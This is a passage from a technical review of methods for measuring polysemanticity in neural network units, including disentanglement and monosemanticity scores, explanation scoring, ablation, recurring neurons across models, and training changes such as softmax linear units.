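Suppose that size and colour each have two equally likely values, so each has an entropy of one bit. To keep the example small, let the importances equal the mutual information:

| | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Unit B | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Unit A's shares are 0.9 and 0.1, which give a score of 0.53. Unit B's shares are equal, so its score is 0. Unit A accounts for 1.0 of the total importance of 1.6, so the layer's disentanglement score is 0.53 × 1.0/1.6 = 0.33. The gap between the two units is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for size and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for colour, an average of 0.4.

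The two measures agree fairly well here, but they can disagree completely:

| What the units carry | Disentanglement score | Mutual information gap |
|---|---|---|
| A carries size, B carries colour | 1 | 1 |
| A carries both, B carries nothing | 0 | 1 |
| A and B both carry size, neither carries colour | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, unit A could have four levels of activation, one for each combination of size and colour. It is as mixed as a unit can be, yet the gap is perfect because no other unit carries either factor. The gap measures whether a factor is spread over several units, so the disentanglement score is a better way to find out whether a unit is mixed.

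Both measures can go wrong if the factors are correlated. Suppose that 90% of large objects are red and 90% of small ones are blue. A unit that encodes only size then also carries 0.53 bits of information about colour. If importance is measured by mutual information, the unit's disentanglement score falls from 1 to 0.07, although the unit has not changed. The trained predictor of Eastwood and Williams is less affected, because it can use a colour unit to predict colour if there is one.

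A larger problem is that photographs and text don't come with a complete list of factors. A unit that mixes size with texture scores 1 if texture is not on the list. These measures are therefore useful mainly for testing training methods on artificial data.

### How alike a unit's strongest inputs are

Even without a list of factors, researchers can check whether the images that activate a unit resemble one another. They convert each image to a vector with a separate, pretrained image encoder and compare the vectors by cosine similarity.

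*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines a monosemanticity score of this kind. Let aₙ be the unit's activation on image *n*, rescaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and let sₙₘ be the similarity of images *n* and *m*. The score is the average similarity, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ,

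where both sums run over all pairs of different images. (The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but then a unit that is off for most images could never reach 0.9, as some of the latents in the study do.)

For example, suppose a unit has activations of 1 and 1 for two pictures of koalas and 0.5 for a truck. The koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the truck. The score is then

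(1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

If the unit ignored the truck, the score would be 0.9.

To compare the score with human judgement, the team showed people 1,000 pairs of image grids. Each grid contained the 16 images that most strongly activated one unit or latent. Three people per pair chose the grid whose images looked more similar and more focused on one thing. The majority choice agreed with the score for 79.0% of pairs. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9, although an appendix table gives 100% for the widest gap. The score can therefore separate very clean units from very mixed ones, but it is hardly better than chance for units with similar scores.

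Human judgments and the score could also be wrong in the same way, since both are based on resemblance. A unit that detects wheels might respond to bicycles, trucks and office chairs. Because these look different, both measures could count the unit as mixed even though it has one clear meaning.

The score also seems unreliable for ordinary units. In the layers of CLIP, the vision-language model under study, the original units all scored close to 0.0135, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. With a different image encoder, the average was about 0.48. A thousand units are unlikely to all be equally mixed. More likely, their scores are similar because these units have no ReLU, so a typical image has a middling activation and receives a substantial weight after rescaling. The score then comes close to the average similarity of two random images, which depends on the encoder.

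The 16 images that activate a unit most strongly form only 120 of the roughly 1.25 billion pairs in a set of 50,000 images, so the score would barely change even if all 16 showed koalas. Sparse autoencoder latents avoid this problem because they are zero for most images, which biases the paper's comparison against the original units.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use only the strongest examples, usually 30, and crop each image to the part that activates the unit. Their clarity measure is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of examples. For their polysemanticity measure, a clustering program divides the examples into two groups. They add up the vectors in each group to get **u** and **v**, and compute

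1 − cos(**u**, **v**),

which is high if the two groups point in different directions.

The table shows what these formulas give if the vectors have length one, two images of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8, and two images of different kinds have a similarity of 0.2. The clustering program puts 15 images in each group.

| A unit's 30 strongest images | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
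| 30 cats | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 15 cats and 15 cars | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 30 unrelated things | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The polysemanticity measure identifies the cat-and-car unit but gives a low score to the unit with no theme, because the sums of two groups of unrelated images are similar. A low score therefore suggests that a unit has a single theme only if clarity is high. The measure also doesn't account for the size of the groups. If only three of the 30 images showed cars and the program separated them from the cats, the score would still be about 0.76.

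In user studies with more than 218 participants, Dreyer and colleagues found correlations above 0.74 between their measures and people's judgements. To judge polysemanticity, participants looked at 20 image patches and said whether they saw one common theme, two, three or more, or none. The two-group measure matched their answers better than clarity did. But the researchers scored "none" as halfway between one theme and several, rather than as fully polysemantic. In a comparison of ways to separate mixed units, *DUNE* (2026) had the best clarity but the second-best polysemanticity, so the choice of measure can change which method ranks first.

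A clustering program will divide any set of images into two groups, whether or not the division means anything. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, therefore argue that cluster scores need a chance baseline. Their index multiplies three scores, calculated from the 50 image patches that activate a unit most strongly. The first measures how well separated the clusters are, the second how closely they match the images' class labels, and the third how clearly each cluster fits a single text label. Before multiplying, they compare each score with its values on randomised data and convert it to a scale on which 0.5 is the chance level.

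The idea is sound, but one of the baselines does not work. To randomise the data for cluster separation, Gupta and Kumar rotate all the image vectors together. A rotation leaves the distances between vectors unchanged, so the clusters remain just as well separated. Apart from random variation in the clustering program, this part of the index should be about 0.5 for every unit. Clustering random sets of 50 patches would be a more useful baseline. The text-label score also fails to check that different clusters get different labels.

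Scores based on the strongest inputs also miss features that activate a unit only weakly.

### Explanations that predict activations

A written explanation of a unit makes a prediction about every input, including those that activate it weakly. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used this to automate the work. They showed GPT-4 text that activated a unit and asked it to write a short explanation, such as "references to films and their characters". A language model then read the explanation and guessed the unit's activation on each token of other text. The score is the correlation between the guessed and the actual activations:

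ρ = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(gᵢ − ḡ) / (*n*σₐσ_g),

where aᵢ and gᵢ are the actual and guessed activations on token *i*, ā and ḡ are their averages, σₐ and σ_g are their standard deviations, and *n* is the number of tokens. A score of 1 means that the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the unit.

Bills and colleagues applied this method to all 307,200 units of the largest GPT-2 model. According to The Decoder, about 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, or about one in 300. OpenAI's post on the work says that the vast majority scored poorly.

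A low score can also mean that the explainer missed a simple pattern, so this result does not show that the vast majority of the units are polysemantic. OpenAI reports that the average score rose with more capable explainers. It also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the unit's activations on them. Neither change affects the units themselves. People also wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. A unit with one unfamiliar function, such as a detector for the edge of a blurred background, which at first confused Olah and colleagues, would probably score badly too. The score can also be low because the model that predicts the activations fails, even with a correct explanation.

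A high score is just as ambiguous. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on the 1% of inputs that contain cats, and an activation of 1 on another 20% that contain various other things. The explanation "cats" misses 95% of the inputs on which the unit is active, but it still has a correlation of 0.93 with the unit's activations, because correlation gives large activations much more weight than small ones.

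An explanation's score measures how well it predicts the unit's activity, so an explanation of a polysemantic unit can score high by listing several concepts. If a unit is equally active for cats and cars, and each appears in 1% of inputs, the explanation "cats" scores 0.70 and "cats or cars" scores 1. To measure mixing, one would have to limit the explanation to a single concept or count the concepts in it.

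Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined which formulas can recognise a correct explanation at all. They illustrate the problem with a unit that is active for pets and six pictures, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Explanation | Share of active inputs that fit it | Share of fitting inputs that are active | Intersection over union |
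|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In many studies, raters only check whether a unit's strongest inputs fit the explanation. This estimates the first column, where "animal" scores as well as "pet". Testing only inputs that fit the explanation estimates the second column, where "dog" scores as well as "pet". An explanation that names only one of a polysemantic unit's concepts is too narrow in the same way as "dog".

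Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on formulas that score how well a label describes a unit. They took a correct set of labels and either removed half of the positive ones at random or added as many false ones. A usable formula should give a lower score in both cases. Of the 18 formulas tested, five passed, including ordinary correlation and the intersection over union that Bau and colleagues used.

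The version of correlation that Bills and colleagues used failed because half of its inputs were those that activated the unit most strongly and the other half were random. Suppose a unit is active only for dogs, which appear in 1% of inputs, and other animals appear in another 1%. Over all inputs, the explanation "animals" scores 0.70. In a sample of 25 strong inputs and 25 random ones, there is a 78% chance that no other animal appears, which gives "animals" a perfect score. On units with known functions, such as the output units of classifiers, ordinary correlation also separated correct from incorrect explanations better, averaging 0.88 compared with 0.66 for the sampled version (1 is perfect).

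*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations more strictly. It checked whether a unit was active on all text that fits its explanation and no other text, and whether changing the unit affected how the model handled the concept. Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates, and changing the units they described had little or no effect.

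Detection scoring takes less compute than guessing a number for every token. A language model reads the explanation and several passages, then predicts only which passages activate the unit. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces the method to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which applies automatic explanation to sparse autoencoder latents.

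Detection scoring depends heavily on which passages the model is shown. Zhang and Wang describe a latent that responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles, and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 100 tokens has a 99% chance of containing neither. The explanation "Socrates" then seems perfect, because Los Angeles never appears and the model correctly answers "inactive" every time. Yes-or-no answers also ignore how active the latent is. Bills and colleagues divided activations into ten levels, but scaled them to the unit's maximum, so a single extreme value can push nearly everything else into the lowest level.

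Zhang and Wang instead take three inputs, with low, medium and high activation, and ask a language model to rank them using only the explanation. Random guessing succeeds one time in six. They tested the method on 80 artificial latents, each with a correct explanation and one that swapped the high- and medium-activation inputs. The ranking test scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 latents, the ten-level method did so for 67, and yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

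The average score of a set of latents can also hide differences between latents that account for much of the total activation and those that account for little. Across more than 600 sparse autoencoders, the language model ordered 61.8% of the triples correctly for the quarter of latents that contribute most to total activation, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, but an average that counts every latent equally gives little weight to those that contribute most to the layer's activity.

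Explanation scores need a comparison with random directions for the same reason that rows of top images do. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and others, in which sparse autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. They also note that a network may not use a feature even if someone can describe it well.

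### Switching units off

Ablation, which fixes a unit's activation at a constant such as zero or its average, tests whether the network uses the unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used this to find out whether units with a clear preference for one class matter more than others. They measured the preference with a class selectivity index,

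S = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average activation over all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

Researchers switched off units in small networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and in a larger ImageNet classifier. A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much accuracy fell when the unit was removed. Units that looked easy to interpret were not generally more important than ones that were hard to interpret.

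Removing units from a finished network does not show whether training needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training by minimising

L = L_task − α*S̄*,

where *S̄* is the average selectivity of the units. A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α discourages them. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero cost only about 2%. In a network trained on a small version of ImageNet, less selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

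This is good evidence that image classifiers don't need units that each respond to a single class. It is much weaker evidence about polysemanticity, because class selectivity is a different property. A unit that detects wheels has one clear meaning but low selectivity, because it is active for many classes. A unit that responds to both cats and cars can have very high selectivity. If its average activation is 3 for one class of cats, 3 for one class of cars and 0 for the other 998 ImageNet classes, μ_rest is only about 0.003, and the index is 0.998. Dividing the unit's second-highest class average by its highest would reveal the mixture, since the ratio is 1.

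Overall accuracy can also understate a unit's importance. If a unit matters for only one of 1,000 equally common classes, switching it off can lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network then gets every image in that class wrong. Redundancy can make a unit appear unimportant too. If a network has two copies of a dog unit, removing either one may change little, although removing both would seriously harm performance.

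To measure mixing by ablation, researchers have to record the damage to each concept separately, as the causal definition of polysemanticity requires. They also have to record the damage on unrelated inputs.

Researchers also need to know how much damage an arbitrary intervention would do. In their ablations, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the change in perplexity for one sense of a word from the change for the other, which removes any damage common to both. Only one of the two groups of sense-selective units scored far above the random units on this measure.

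### Choosing a measure

None of these methods directly measures how many unrelated features a unit carries. A researcher who calls a unit polysemantic therefore needs a measure that fits the claim and a control for other factors that could produce the same score.

| Method | Question it answers | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement score | Does the unit carry only one of the listed factors? | Data in which the factors vary independently, and a check for missing factors |
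| Mutual information gap | Does only one unit carry each factor? | A separate score for each unit, to detect one unit that carries everything |
| Monosemanticity score or clarity | Do the inputs that activate the unit resemble one another? | The same score for random images, and a second image encoder |
| Two-group polysemanticity | Do the strongest inputs form two different groups? | The same clustering on random sets of images, and a check that clarity is not low everywhere |
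| Explanation or detection scoring | Does a description predict when the unit is active? | Inputs with weak as well as strong activations, a limit of one concept per explanation, and random directions |
| Class selectivity index | Does the unit prefer one class to the average of the rest? | The response to the second-strongest class |
| Ablation | Does the network use the unit, and for which concepts? | Ablation of random units with similar activity, with separate results for each concept |

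## How mixed the units of real networks are

No one has counted the polysemantic units in a large network, but researchers have measured related properties across whole populations of units, such as whether a unit has a counterpart in another network or whether people can predict which images activate it.

### Units that recur in other networks

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (June 2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues searched language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion for Rosetta Neurons, units whose activity recurs in independently trained models. They gave two models the same inputs and correlated the activity of every multilayer-perceptron unit in one with that of every such unit in the other. Two units match if each is the other's most correlated counterpart. If unit 7 in model A correlates best with unit 12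 in model B, but unit 12 correlates better with unit 30 in model A, units 7 and 12 do not match. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so some matches may be weak.

For language, they compared models from the Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families on about 10 million tokens. For vision, they compared image generators with image encoders such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2, on 50,000 generated images. In both cases the number of matches grew more slowly than the number of units *N*, roughly in proportion to *N*ᵅ, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, a model with ten times the units has 10⁰·⁶ ≈ 4 times the matches, so the share of units with a match falls to about 40% of its former value (32% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0.7).

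Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in more than size, so Dravid and colleagues isolated size by comparing two training runs of each of five Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same way. The exponent was 0.68.

| Parameters | Units | Matches | Share of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 17% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 13% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12% |
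| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 9% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5% |

A larger pool of units offers more chances for accidental matches, but these were rare. Before training, the same Pythia models had between 51 and 143 matches. Untrained networks in general had few, and the number did not grow steadily with size. When the team shuffled one trained model's activations so that they no longer corresponded to the same inputs, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

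The exact exponents are less certain than the trend. Power laws fitted the counts almost perfectly, but four of the ten curves have only three model sizes, and a power law often fits three points well. One family of vision models, DINOv3, showed no steady growth. Its training adds constraints on intermediate representations, and Dravid and colleagues suspect these changed how its units are organised.

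*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), an earlier survey, used a stricter rule. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues ran 100 million tokens through five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random weights. For each unit, they took its highest correlation with any unit in another copy and subtracted its highest correlation with a randomly rotated version of that copy's units. They called a unit universal if this difference, averaged over the other copies, was above 0.5. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 units (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 4.16% in GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M.

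Gurnee and colleagues wondered whether larger models have a smaller share of universal units, and the newer survey supports that. But size cannot explain the gap between GPT2-small and Pythia-160M, which have the same number of units. The share also depends heavily on the matching rule. In Pythia-160M, the mutual-match rule finds about seven times as many recurring units as the stricter one. Neither rule draws a natural line between universal units and the rest, so the change with size is more informative than any single percentage.

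### A model of the shrinking share

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a version of the capacity argument, in which a network has more features than units and can isolate only some of those features. They rank features by importance and assume that the feature at rank *r* has importance *r*⁻ᵝ, with β above 1. The feature's isolation score sᵣ is the variance it contributes to the unit that isolates it best, divided by the variance from everything else in that unit. For example, a dog feature that accounts for three quarters of the variance in that unit has a score of 3.

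The model then maximises

Σ *r*⁻ᵝ log(1 + sᵣ),

with the total of all the scores limited to a fixed multiple of *N*. The logarithm means that making a mixed unit somewhat cleaner helps more than perfecting a clean one. At the optimum, a little extra isolation is equally valuable for every feature that has any, so *r*⁻ᵝ/(1 + sᵣ) is the same for all of them. If r₀ is the rank at which the score reaches zero, then

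sᵣ = (r₀/*r*)ᵝ − 1

for features above that rank in importance, and zero for the rest. The scores add up to an amount that grows roughly as r₀ᵝ, so r₀ grows as *N* to the power 1/β.

If β is 2 and r₀ is 10, the most important feature has a score of 99 and the fifth has a score of 3. If a score of 3 is enough for a match, five features have matching units. A network with roughly four times as many units has r₀ = 20, so ten features score at least 3, twice as many as before. The average score of the matched features also rises, from about 28 to 61, so the recurring units should become cleaner as networks grow. But a growing number of less important features still have to share units.

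Units with higher scores are easier to match between networks because they correlate more strongly. If a feature has score *s* in two networks, and each network mixes it with different things, the correlation between its two units is *s*/(1 + *s*), which is 0.75 for a score of 3 and 0.2 for a score of 0.25.

The model accounts for slow growth but does not predict how slow it is. Exponents between 0.5 and 0.7 require a β between about 1.4 and 2, and the team has no independent measurement of β. Simulations reproduced the expected exponents, but the team had built the predicted isolation scores into the artificial activations, so the simulations tested the matching procedure and not whether training allocates capacity this way.

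The assumption that different networks mix features differently may also be wrong. If the data make certain pairings more likely, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a unit that responds to both cats and cars could recur across networks and count as a Rosetta Neuron.

### Do recurring units have fewer meanings?

Dravid and colleagues used several proxies to test whether matched units become more selective in larger models. In language models, a unit's output weights determine which tokens it makes more or less likely. The team measured how similar these weights are to each token's output vector and calculated the kurtosis of the similarities, which is high if the unit strongly affects only a few tokens. Average kurtosis rose with model size for matched units in the Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, but stayed close to that of a normal distribution for other units.

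For vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a unit, with maps of where it was active, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the image generators, a higher proportion of matched units passed this test in larger models, while a lower proportion of other units did. As a check, GPT-5.4 had to pick out the five images that activate a unit from ten new ones. It classified 79% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that it could recognise what activates a unit, but not that the unit responds to only one thing, because a judge could do equally well on a unit that responds to two.

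The third proxy, which works for both kinds of model, is the kurtosis of a unit's values just before the nonlinearity. It gave the same contrast, but it mainly measures how rarely a unit is strongly active. Suppose an on-off unit responds to cats and cars, which each appear in 1% of images and never together. The unit is on for 2% of images and has a kurtosis of 48, the same as an on-off unit that responds to a single feature found in 2% of images.

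Gurnee and colleagues also found that universal units have high kurtosis, while other units typically have a kurtosis of about 3. They examined the universal units directly and found that many had clear functions. Some respond to one word, some to a comma in the previous token, and others to a position in the text or a topic such as medicine. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, they found units that respond most strongly to the letter by itself and less to tokens that begin with it.

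Many of these units had near duplicates in the same model. Gurnee and colleagues consider the possibility that the duplicates respond to the same common feature but that each also responds to different rare ones. This fits the finding that very few pairs had almost identical weights, though the duplicates could instead be independent estimates of the same feature. A unit can therefore recur and seem to respond to one feature on its strongest examples while still being polysemantic.

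The best evidence of a narrow function comes from a single unit in Pythia-6.9B. Dravid and colleagues used its average activation to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in six languages, stopping when they had as many tokens as the collection's JavaScript contains. The selection had an F1 score of 0.98, which combines the share of selected functions that are JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions selected. An unmatched unit in the same layer scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection, although the text that activated it most strongly elsewhere had also looked like JavaScript. That unit responded to web code more generally, including PHP. The team chose the most active JavaScript unit among the matched ones, so it probably has a narrower function than most.

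Matched units also matter more for the network's predictions. In Pythia-160M, setting 2,672 of them (about 7% of the model's units) to zero damaged predictions far more than zeroing the same number of other units from the same layers.

### Early and middle layers

The 2026 survey found no consistent pattern across layers in recurring units. Earlier work on specific features found a clearer difference between layers. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to detect over 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each classifier could use only a limited number of units, sometimes just one. A unit that was enough on its own to detect a feature was a candidate for being the only unit that represents it.

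Researchers looked in early layers for units that detect compound words such as "social security", whose parts mean something different on their own. Many single units almost perfectly distinguished a compound from other word pairs containing one of its words. But on a wider range of text, these units responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For example, one unit in the smallest model detected "prime factors", but in a much larger collection of text, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

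Combining units removed most of the ambiguity. Three units in one layer all responded to "social security", but the other things they responded to differed, so the sum of their activations separated "social security" from nearly everything else. This is the coarse coding of Hinton and colleagues applied to phrases. It works well for two-token phrases because only one can end at any given token, so the units never represent two at once.

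Gurnee and colleagues also found large input weights and strongly negative offsets in roughly the first quarter of the layers. Toy models suggest that a network needs both to filter out interference, so the team concluded that early layers use much more superposition. This evidence is indirect because the weights could have that pattern for another reason. In the 2024 survey, universal units also tended to have large weights and negative offsets, which the researchers took as signs of clean units.

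Middle layers contained units that seemed to represent the context, such as French text or the programming language Go. One unit was active on "return", a word many programming languages use, only in Go code. Switching off a context unit mainly harmed predictions in its own context. Still, the team stressed that it is hard to prove such a unit has a single meaning, because no sample of text can rule out a response to something very rare. The French unit also responded to French names in English text. Another unit identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but less than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare in the test data to affect the score.

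On average, classifiers needed fewer units per feature as models grew. The number fell for programming languages and facts about people, barely fell for parts of speech and compound words, and rose for some simple features. For example, a small model may have one unit for words in capitals, while a larger one may have separate units for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. The drop for programming languages fits Dravid and colleagues' finding that the strongest examples of matched units shift towards code and mathematics in larger models.

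### Readability in larger vision models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 767 units from nine vision models with human participants. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

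When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about 1 million to 400 million images. None had more readable units than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), the old classifier that contains the cat-and-car unit.

The 80% figure overstates how well people understood units in all of the models, because the new images were the most extreme ones available. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply. People had understood what activates a unit most strongly, but not how it behaves otherwise. The researchers also found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit activates and how well people understood it, which is a reason to be cautious about using kurtosis as a proxy for clean units.

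A year later, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated the test with a program that answers the same questions by measuring how similar each new image is to the two sets of examples. Its scores for individual units correlated with people's scores at 0.80, about as high as the noise in the human scores allows. The program also predicted which units in two networks would be easiest and hardest for people, and new participants' results confirmed its predictions.

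Zimmermann and colleagues used this program to score more than 70 million units from 835 models. More accurate models tended to have less readable units. The nine-model study had found no such relation when people saw photographs, probably because it had only nine averages to compare, each from a small sample of units. Readability also depended on a layer's position and width. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports no correlation between readability and performance in six vision transformers, but it tested the latents of sparse autoencoders, whose directions may differ from those of units.

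Like explanation scores, these tests measure how predictable a unit is, not how many meanings it has.

### Changes during training

Ait Hou and Hwa credit Wu and others (2025) with tracking how polysemanticity emerges during training. Other work has followed recurrence and readability, which bear on it less directly. Dravid and colleagues counted matches between two runs of Pythia at several points in training:

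| Training step | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 410 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 97 | 106 |
| 1,000 | 254 | 5,192 | 9,770 |
| 10,000 | 194 | 2,905 | 3,787 |
| 25,000 | 513 | 3,186 | 5,154 |
| 143,000 | 517 | 3,156 | 5,178 |

In the two larger models, the count rose sharply, fell by roughly half or more, and then settled. Perhaps both runs first learn the same simple patterns, such as which words are common, and diverge as they learn rarer ones. But the counts alone are not enough to tell whether the early matches were clean units that later became mixed.

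*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports a steadier rise in the share of universal units, which continued throughout training, especially in deeper layers. Most units that were universal at one checkpoint remained so at later ones. The two results may be compatible, because this study counted units as universal only if their correlations exceeded a threshold. Existing matches could strengthen enough to pass it while the number of mutual matches stays the same.

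In vision models, Zimmermann and colleagues' automated scores for the readability of units again tended to fall as training made the classifier more accurate.

### Why larger models can look both cleaner and more mixed

Dravid and colleagues found that units become more selective as models grow, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues found no improvement or a decline. Part of the disagreement arises because the two teams averaged over different units. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of a model's units have matches, and that 60% of those are clean, compared with 20% of the rest. Overall, 24% are clean. In a model with ten times as many units, matched units might make up only 4%. Even if 80% of them are clean, the overall figure falls to about 20% if the share among the other units drops from 20% to 18%. The overall figure can fall in this way when the cleaner group becomes a smaller share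 of the whole.

Differences between the measures probably explain some of the remaining disagreement. GPT-5.4's task was to judge whether one feature explained all the images that most strongly activated a unit, while Zimmermann's participants only had to predict which image would activate it. Running the prediction test separately on matched and unmatched units would show how much of the disagreement comes from the difference in measures.

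The findings about layers differ for another reason. In the Pythia language models, the early layers seem to be the most mixed, whereas in the image classifier InceptionV1 the proportion of mixed units rises with depth. A language model's early layers have to recognise a very large number of phrases, while an image classifier's early layers detect a fairly small set of edges and colours. If mixing depends on how many features a layer has to represent with its units, there is no reason to expect it to change with depth in the same way in both.

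## Whether training can produce cleaner units

If units are mixed only because a layer has too few of them, getting clean units should always mean sacrificing something. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines polysemanticity in these terms, with a neuron encoding several features "to accommodate the model's limited number of neurons". But if mixing is only one of several equally good solutions, a change in training might remove it without any sacrifice.

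### Clean and mixed networks with the same loss

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger tested this on artificial data in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. They generated 512 features, each present in one in 64 examples, and used a fixed random matrix to compress the feature values into 64 numbers. A network with one layer of ReLU units had to recover all 512 values from those numbers.

Because they knew the features, they could measure mixing directly. If hᵢ(Fⱼ) is the activation of unit *i* when only feature *j* is present, with value 1, the unit's score is

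rᵢ = maxⱼ hᵢ(Fⱼ) / Σⱼ max(0, hᵢ(Fⱼ)).

The score divides a unit's strongest response to any one feature by the sum of its responses to all features, with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. A unit that responds equally to cats and cars, and to nothing else, scores 0.5. A unit counted as monosemantic only if it scored above 0.999. This is a strict standard, since a unit with an activation of 1 for one feature and 0.001 for each of ten others scores 0.990 and fails.

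With 1,024 units, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different units. At low rates, many units were mixed, and most of those responded to most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one clean unit each, five had two, and the other four had nearly clean units. Clean units were therefore possible on this task, but a low loss didn't guarantee them. As in the collision model of Lecomte and colleagues, the outcome depended on the path training took.

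The clean units had moderately negative offsets, which help filter out interference, while the mixed ones had positive offsets. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all the offsets near −1. No unit is active at first, so training on the loss alone would not change them, but a small weight decay on the offsets slowly moves them toward zero until units begin to respond. This produced mostly clean networks at every learning rate, with a comparable or slightly lower loss. An L1 penalty on activity could make units about as clean, but at a slightly higher loss.

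Even these networks kept some highly mixed units, roughly one more than the number of inputs. There were 33 with 32 inputs, about 65 with 64, and 130 with 128. Together, these units mainly compute a linear correction to the network's output, so a few mixed units may be useful even when every feature has a clean unit.

Whether the negative starting offsets raised the loss depended on the width of the layer:

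| Units (for 512 features) | Loss compared with ordinary starting offsets |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

The number of clean units also depended on how often features occurred. Almost none remained when an average of 128 features, twice the number of inputs, were present at once. In a second task, computing absolute values, the cleaner networks had a lower loss, but producing them reliably required a higher learning rate or slower weight decay in addition to negative starting offsets.

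To avoid the extra computation that wider layers need, the team tried giving them a fixed, random set of connections, but even modest sparsity raised the loss considerably.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make units cleaner in language models with up to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters. They replaced the usual activation function with one that makes the units in a layer compete:

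SoLU(**x**)ᵢ = xᵢ exp(xᵢ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ).

In a layer of four units, the input (2, 0, 0, 0) gives the first unit an activation of about 1.4. The input (1, 1, 1, 1) has the same length but gives each unit an activation of only 0.25. A feature on one axis therefore keeps most of its size, while one spread over many axes shrinks.

With this change alone, units seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation after the activation function restored performance to that of ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training was less than 1% slower. Results on standard language tests were also similar overall, although the new models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions.

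Some of the researchers compared the units by looking at about 20 passages that strongly activated each one, without knowing which model it came from. They spent one or two minutes on each unit and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the new activation function and extra normalisation together raised the share of interpretable units from about 35% to about 60%. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but the usual activation function scored about halfway between, so the new function was not responsible for the whole gain.

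In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. That is about 20 versus 25 of the 60 units taken from each model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes.

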